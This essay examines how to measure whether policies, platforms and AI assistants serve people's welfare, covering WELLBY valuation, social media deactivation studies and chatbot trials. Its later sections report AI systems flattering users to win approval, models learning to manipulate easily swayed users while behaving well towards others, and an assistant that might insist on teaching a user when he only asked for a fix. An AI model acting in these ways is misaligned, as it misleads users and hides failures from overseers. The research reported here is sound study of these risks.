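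Feelings also have a duration, and an hour is the same length for everyone. Tomas has eight unpleasant hours a day and Mara has four, even if he feels everything three times as strongly as she does. So the U-index can compare their days without a common unit of intensity, provided that "unpleasant" means the same to both of them. Choices provide neither a shared unit like time nor a neutral point. Equivalent income can express preferences in a public unit, but only after someone has chosen the reference conditions.

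The advantage shrinks once a hedonist adds up intensities, because whether Mara's 20 is more than Tomas's 8 depends on how strongly each of them feels. Harsanyi's argument makes it reasonable to assume that they don't differ by a factor of two and a half, but neither their diaries nor their ratings of Ana can confirm it. Still, this is an assumption about facts, so better evidence about brains and behaviour could count against it. A preference theorist who uses the zero–one rule is deciding how much each person's preferences should count, and no such evidence could correct that decision.

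## Judging whether a policy, a platform or an AI system serves people

Governments can't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of welfare, or for psychologists to find a common unit of feeling. Officials deciding whether to pay for a flood barrier have to put some value on sparing people a flood, and that value can depend on which measure of welfare they use.

### Two prices for the same flood

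The British Treasury's rules for appraising public spending start from market prices. If there is no market price, officials can infer a value from behaviour, such as what people pay to live near a park. Failing that, they can ask people what they would pay, although HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. Officials can also use *wellbeing valuation*, in which researchers compare, for example, the life satisfaction ratings of people who had a flood with those of similar people who didn't, without asking anyone to put a value on the flood.

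Officials convert the result into money so they can compare it with costs. Their unit is the *WELLBY*, one point of life satisfaction on the 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a scheme raises each participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person per year.

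The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the government's value of £70,158 for a year of life in full health. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would rate 1. A year in full health is then worth seven points, so each point is worth about £10,000. The 1 is partly a guess, and a small survey put the figure nearer 2, which would raise the value of a point to about £11,700.

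The higher estimate comes from the relationship between income and life satisfaction. The Treasury assumes that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 times the increase in the natural logarithm of income, so a small improvement is worth a person's income divided by 1.96 per point. At average earnings of £30,673, that is about £15,600 per point.

By this formula, someone who earns £60,000 would pay three times as much for a point as someone who earns £20,000, but the Treasury uses one price for everyone, on grounds of equity. If the price rose with income, a park in a rich district would seem more valuable than an identical park in a poor one, even if both raised residents' satisfaction equally. Both the single price and one that gives richer people more weight are value judgements.

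The guidance includes a case in which researchers valued the same events both ways, for customers of the water company Anglian Water.

| Type of flooding | What customers said they would pay | WELLBY value | WELLBY range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £32,869 | £42,172 | £33,000–£52,000 |
| Sewage inside the home | £101,500 | £145,220 | £112,000–£179,000 |
| Sewage outside the home | £7,200 | £16,375 | £13,000–£20,000 |

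All three of the customers' figures fall below the bottom of the WELLBY range. If preventing sewage from flooding a garden cost £10,000 per property, the work would be poor value by the customers' figures but very good value by the WELLBY range.

HM Treasury suggests that the figures differ because the life satisfaction data came from people who had been through a flood, while the survey asked about reducing a hypothetical risk. That is a reason to trust the WELLBY here, since few people can imagine living with the after-effects of sewage for six months. But the WELLBY value per property depends heavily on the steps the researchers took after estimating the effect on life satisfaction. Indoor sewage flooding lowered life satisfaction by an estimated 0.508 points for six months, a loss worth about £3,300 for one person, and the value per property is 44 times that.

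### Adler's objections

Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that satisfaction ratings could be evidence of how far people have got what they prefer or of how good their experiences are, and that supporters of the surveys often shift between these two interpretations.

Adler thinks ratings are poor evidence of preferences. Suppose Phyllis earns £40,000 and lives with dirty air, Gina earns £35,000 and lives with clean air, and both rate their lives 7. An economist might infer that clean air is worth £5,000 a year to each of them. But perhaps both women would rather have Phyllis's life, and Gina gives the same life a higher rating than Phyllis does. Gina would rate Phyllis's life 9, and Phyllis would rate Gina's 4. Clean air is then worth less than £5,000 a year to both. If the two women also want different things, the economist can learn even less from their ratings.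 Adler concludes that anyone who wants to know people's preferences should ask them about trade-offs directly.

(Averaging over thousands of respondents won't help if people with clean air tend to give higher numbers for other reasons.)

Ratings are better evidence of how people feel, but one objection to relying on them is that people care about more than their feelings. Adler describes a study of people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Their life satisfaction was only slightly lower than that of former patients whose bowels worked again, and their moods were, if anything, better. Yet on average they would have given up 16% of their remaining years to return to perfect health.

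The value of a treatment that restores normal bowel function depends heavily on the measure used. If it raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points, its WELLBY value would be £1,300 a year. If it is worth 16% of a healthy year, its value is about £11,200. If the treatment cost £5,000 a year, a health service would refuse to provide it under the first measure but agree under the second.

Adler acknowledges that the patients may have been wrong about how much happier they would be, and the moods of the former patients suggest they were. A hedonist would therefore trust the ratings. But the patients knew what living with a colostomy was like, so their answers deserve more weight than a healthy person's guess about a flood. The patients may also have wanted a working body for its own sake, which the ratings can't rule out.

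The Treasury still allows both methods. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor whether she planned to update the 2021 guidance, and she announced no plan to do so (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

### What Facebook is worth to the people who use it

Facebook's users pay nothing for it, so economists have to estimate its value without a price. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100 and the average about $180. The average implies that four weeks of Facebook are worth about $31 billion to its roughly 172 million American users.

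The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

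As a rough calculation, suppose a standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points and leaving has the same effect on it. Leaving would then add 0.18 points for four weeks, which is worth £180 at the Treasury's price of £13,000 a WELLBY. Yet the users wanted compensation for leaving. This is only an illustration, and the Treasury itself warns against relying on life satisfaction for such small changes. But the measures differ on whether leaving is a cost or a benefit, and a better exchange rate between points and pounds wouldn't change that.

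After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it less and asked for less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may therefore exaggerate what Facebook is worth to its users. Perhaps people had overestimated how much they would miss it. That would fit a problem the Treasury's rules recognise, where a product is worse for people than they realise. But four weeks away could also have changed what people wanted, and a preference theorist would then have to decide which preferences count. The main comparison included only users who would accept about $102 or less to leave, so we learn little from it about those who valued Facebook most.

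*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid more than a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks, while the rest stayed off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations more among people who left Facebook for six weeks than among those who left for one. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. Exploratory analysis suggests that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

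Since the control group also took a week off, the study measures the effect of five extra weeks away. If the first week had a lasting benefit, the full effect of leaving is larger. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that a post on X had called the results "shocking", and objected that the study found little evidence of harm. It also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. The effect on a typical user is certainly small, about two percentiles for Facebook. The total effect on society depends on how many people experience it and for how long.

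### When users would rather everyone left

Another problem with payments to leave is that they measure what Facebook is worth to a person whose friends are still on it. A student may keep Instagram mainly because parties are organised there, and wish they were organised elsewhere.

Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if no one else left, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. To make the choices count, the researchers told students that their choices might be carried out.

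Suppose a typical TikTok user's present situation is worth $0 to her. Leaving alone is then worth −$59, and leaving with everyone else is worth +$28. She and everyone like her stay, although they would all prefer to leave together. Watching her choices will never reveal this preference, because nobody offers her a campus without TikTok.

This result shows that preferences can support opposite verdicts when the alternatives change, but it doesn't require anyone to reject preference theory. The finding is limited because students' social lives overlap unusually closely, and a student who would pay for everyone to leave may be thinking of her classmates' welfare as well as her own.

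| Measure | Finding | Verdict on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to leave alone | Users want to be compensated | Good for users |
| Reported feelings | Users feel slightly better away from it | Slightly bad for users |
| Payment for everyone to leave | Users would pay | Bad for users as a group |
| List including friendship and knowledge | More time with friends, less knowledge of the news | Depends on the weights |

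### Replacing clicks with a better target

Platform companies mostly measure engagement, such as clicks, comments and time spent. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, doubt that engagement can stand in for well-being. They also doubt the usual remedy of encouraging users to spend their time more deliberately, because it makes each user responsible for effects that partly come from her income, housing or health. A lonely night-shift worker and a student with many friends could each spend two hours on the same app, with very different effects on their lives.

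One alternative is to predict how content will make people feel. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues paid online workers to compare short videos by how pleasant they were to watch. They used comparisons of 26,670 videos to train models that give each new video a pleasantness score. The researchers observed only how strangers rank clips. They chose to treat pleasantness as a measure of well-being, and cite hedonist philosophers in support.

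A platform that ranked videos this way might show fewer clips that provoke envy or anger. It would also have a reason to hide a report on a famine. Mazeika and colleagues discourage such uses of their data, though their concern is that the workers may not represent people from other cultures.

Another option is to ask users which posts they want to see. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter in 2023. They found that the engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts about political opponents, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. A user who says she wants a calmer feed can miss opinions she would have been better off knowing about.

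### Chatbots and loneliness

An AI assistant can affect a person's life more broadly than a list of posts can, because it can be a tutor, adviser or companion. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that people's relationships with assistants should benefit them, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or dependence. They add that developers mostly test the model on its own, and that such tests can't show what happens to the people who use it.

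The results of user trials depend on when researchers ask their questions. In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, people's loneliness fell about as much after talking to an AI companion as after talking to another person. People rated their own loneliness, mostly just before and after a conversation. A companion that makes someone less lonely for an evening could still make it easier for them to put off finding friends.

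A longer trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, also from 2025, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assignments had mixed effects. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

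The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, though, so this last result doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

The participants supplied all the scores in both studies, but the researchers decided what to ask. Counting emotional dependence as a bad outcome is a judgement that questionnaire answers can't justify. Most people depend emotionally on their friends, and we don't usually think worse of the friendship for it. The judgement is easier to defend for a chatbot, which a company can change or withdraw overnight.

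### When people approve of what weakens them

Developers often rely on users' immediate approval, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how reliable such approval is in two experiments with about 1,600 people. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that tended to take their side, and others with a model that didn't. The first group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

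The flattering model does better on a measure of approval, but probably not on one that includes friendship. The researchers observed people's intentions, not whether they later apologised, and some participants may have been right to refuse to apologise. The researchers' view that making peace is usually better is plausible, but a woman whose friend has cheated her might be better off without the friend.

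In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, then at Anthropic, and three colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. A model classified each conversation by whether it risked giving the user false beliefs, replacing her own value judgements or leading her to act against her values. For example, a user might ask the assistant to write a message to her partner and send it word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk, but tended to give poor ratings when they seemed to have acted on the assistant's advice.

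The standard here is meant to be the user's own values, which makes it less paternalistic than a fixed list of goods. But the researchers saw only conversations, and a model had to infer each user's values from a few paragraphs. A user who copies a message may be surrendering her judgement, or she may just dislike writing.

Other researchers score the answers themselves. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo and its collaborators released in 2025, tests a model with 1,229 questions. Other language models judge the answers in seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. The best of the first 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The score uses no data about users' lives, so it measures how well a model's answers match the designers' idea of flourishing, not whether anyone flourished after reading them.

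How the benchmark combines the areas matters as much as which areas it includes. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so one low score lowers the overall score sharply. A model that scores 90 in six areas and 10 in faith has an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. A religious user may think this is right, but a secular user could reasonably ask why the model's handling of faith should lower its score so much, especially since the Global Flourishing Study's index covers the other six areas but not religion.

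### Turning a measure into a target

All these measures become less reliable once a system optimises for them. Suppose an assistant plans Tomas's ten free evenings each month. An evening of films gives him 2 points of pleasure, and an evening with friends gives him 1.8 points of pleasure and 1 of friendship. He now spends five evenings on each, for 19 points of pleasure and 5 of friendship. An assistant that maximises pleasure will schedule films for all ten evenings. He gains one point of pleasure and loses all five of friendship, which leaves him worse off if a point of friendship is worth more than a fifth of a point of pleasure.

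The pleasure scores were accurate. Before the assistant took over, pleasure may even have been fair evidence of how Tomas's life was going, because people with good friends tend to enjoy themselves. But the assistant looks for whatever raises the score, including the unusual cases in which someone feels pleasure without having good friends.

In 2020, computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising the goods it counts will push uncounted goods that compete for the same limited resources down to the lowest possible level. A weak optimiser does less harm, so an incomplete measure can be acceptable in an annual report but dangerous as the goal of a system that adjusts itself every day.

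OpenAI had a mild version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that limited flattery.

A system can also raise its score by changing the people who rate it. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well towards everyone else. An average over all users would have hidden the problem. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but companies also have far more feedback from them.

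Life satisfaction ratings can be abused in the same way. Suppose a government spends £20 a person on a campaign that reminds people how much worse off others are, and ratings rise by 0.1 points for a month. The WELLBY value is about £108 a person, more than five times the cost, although nobody's circumstances have changed. A hedonist could accept that benefit if people really felt better, but there would be no benefit if they had only become readier to answer "8".

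Measuring how many of people's preferences are satisfied doesn't avoid the problem, because an assistant can influence what people want. Suppose it can satisfy 60% of Tomas's current preferences, many of which depend on other people. If it gradually got him to care only about films and games, it could satisfy 95%, and by his new preferences he would be doing very well. Judging the result by his original preferences would remove the incentive to change them, but it would also count against an assistant that introduced him to music he came to love.

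Developers can reduce these risks by checking a system against evidence they didn't train it on, such as users' ratings a month later or the views of people close to them. This works only as long as nobody turns the check into a new target.

### The opposite danger

Counting more goods, the obvious response to these problems, gives designers more opportunities to impose their own values, and more excuses. Docherty and Biega ask designers to make their value judgements explicit and consult the people affected, much as Alexandrova asks researchers to do.

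Suppose leaving a platform raises a user's happiness by 0.1 and lowers her knowledge of the news by 0.2, on comparable scales. The platform is bad for her overall if knowledge has less than a third of the total weight, and good for her if it has more. A company that can choose the weight after seeing such results can always report that it serves its users. If it had promised only to make users happier, outsiders could use the same results to show that it had failed.

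A broad measure can also make a system overbearing. Tomas may ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet error so that he can leave work and see Ben. An assistant designed to promote knowledge might insist on teaching him to fix it himself. Its designers would then have put learning above friendship for him, and a good score on their benchmark would mean only that the assistant did what they wanted.

The right remedy for the two dangers depends on the case. The more strongly a system optimises, and the harder it is for people to leave, the worse it is to omit something that matters to them. Engagement is a poor goal for a platform because platforms optimise strongly and are hard to leave, particularly if the students who want everyone to leave TikTok are typical. When someone is only judging a system, a short list of separate results is often more useful than one broad score. Readers can then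 see that Facebook's users felt slightly better without it but knew less about the news, and decide for themselves how much each result matters.

A company has much less room for excuses if it has to publish its list, weights and tests before it sees the results, though the weights could still be wrong. An assistant also has less need for a single set of weights than a flood barrier does, because everyone in the town has to share the barrier. Tomas can tell his assistant that he wants his evenings free for his friends, and Mara can tell hers that she would rather have the films. The designers still have to decide what the assistant should do when a user's instructions seem likely to make her lonelier. Her approval of the result can't settle that, because the assistant may have helped to produce that approval.
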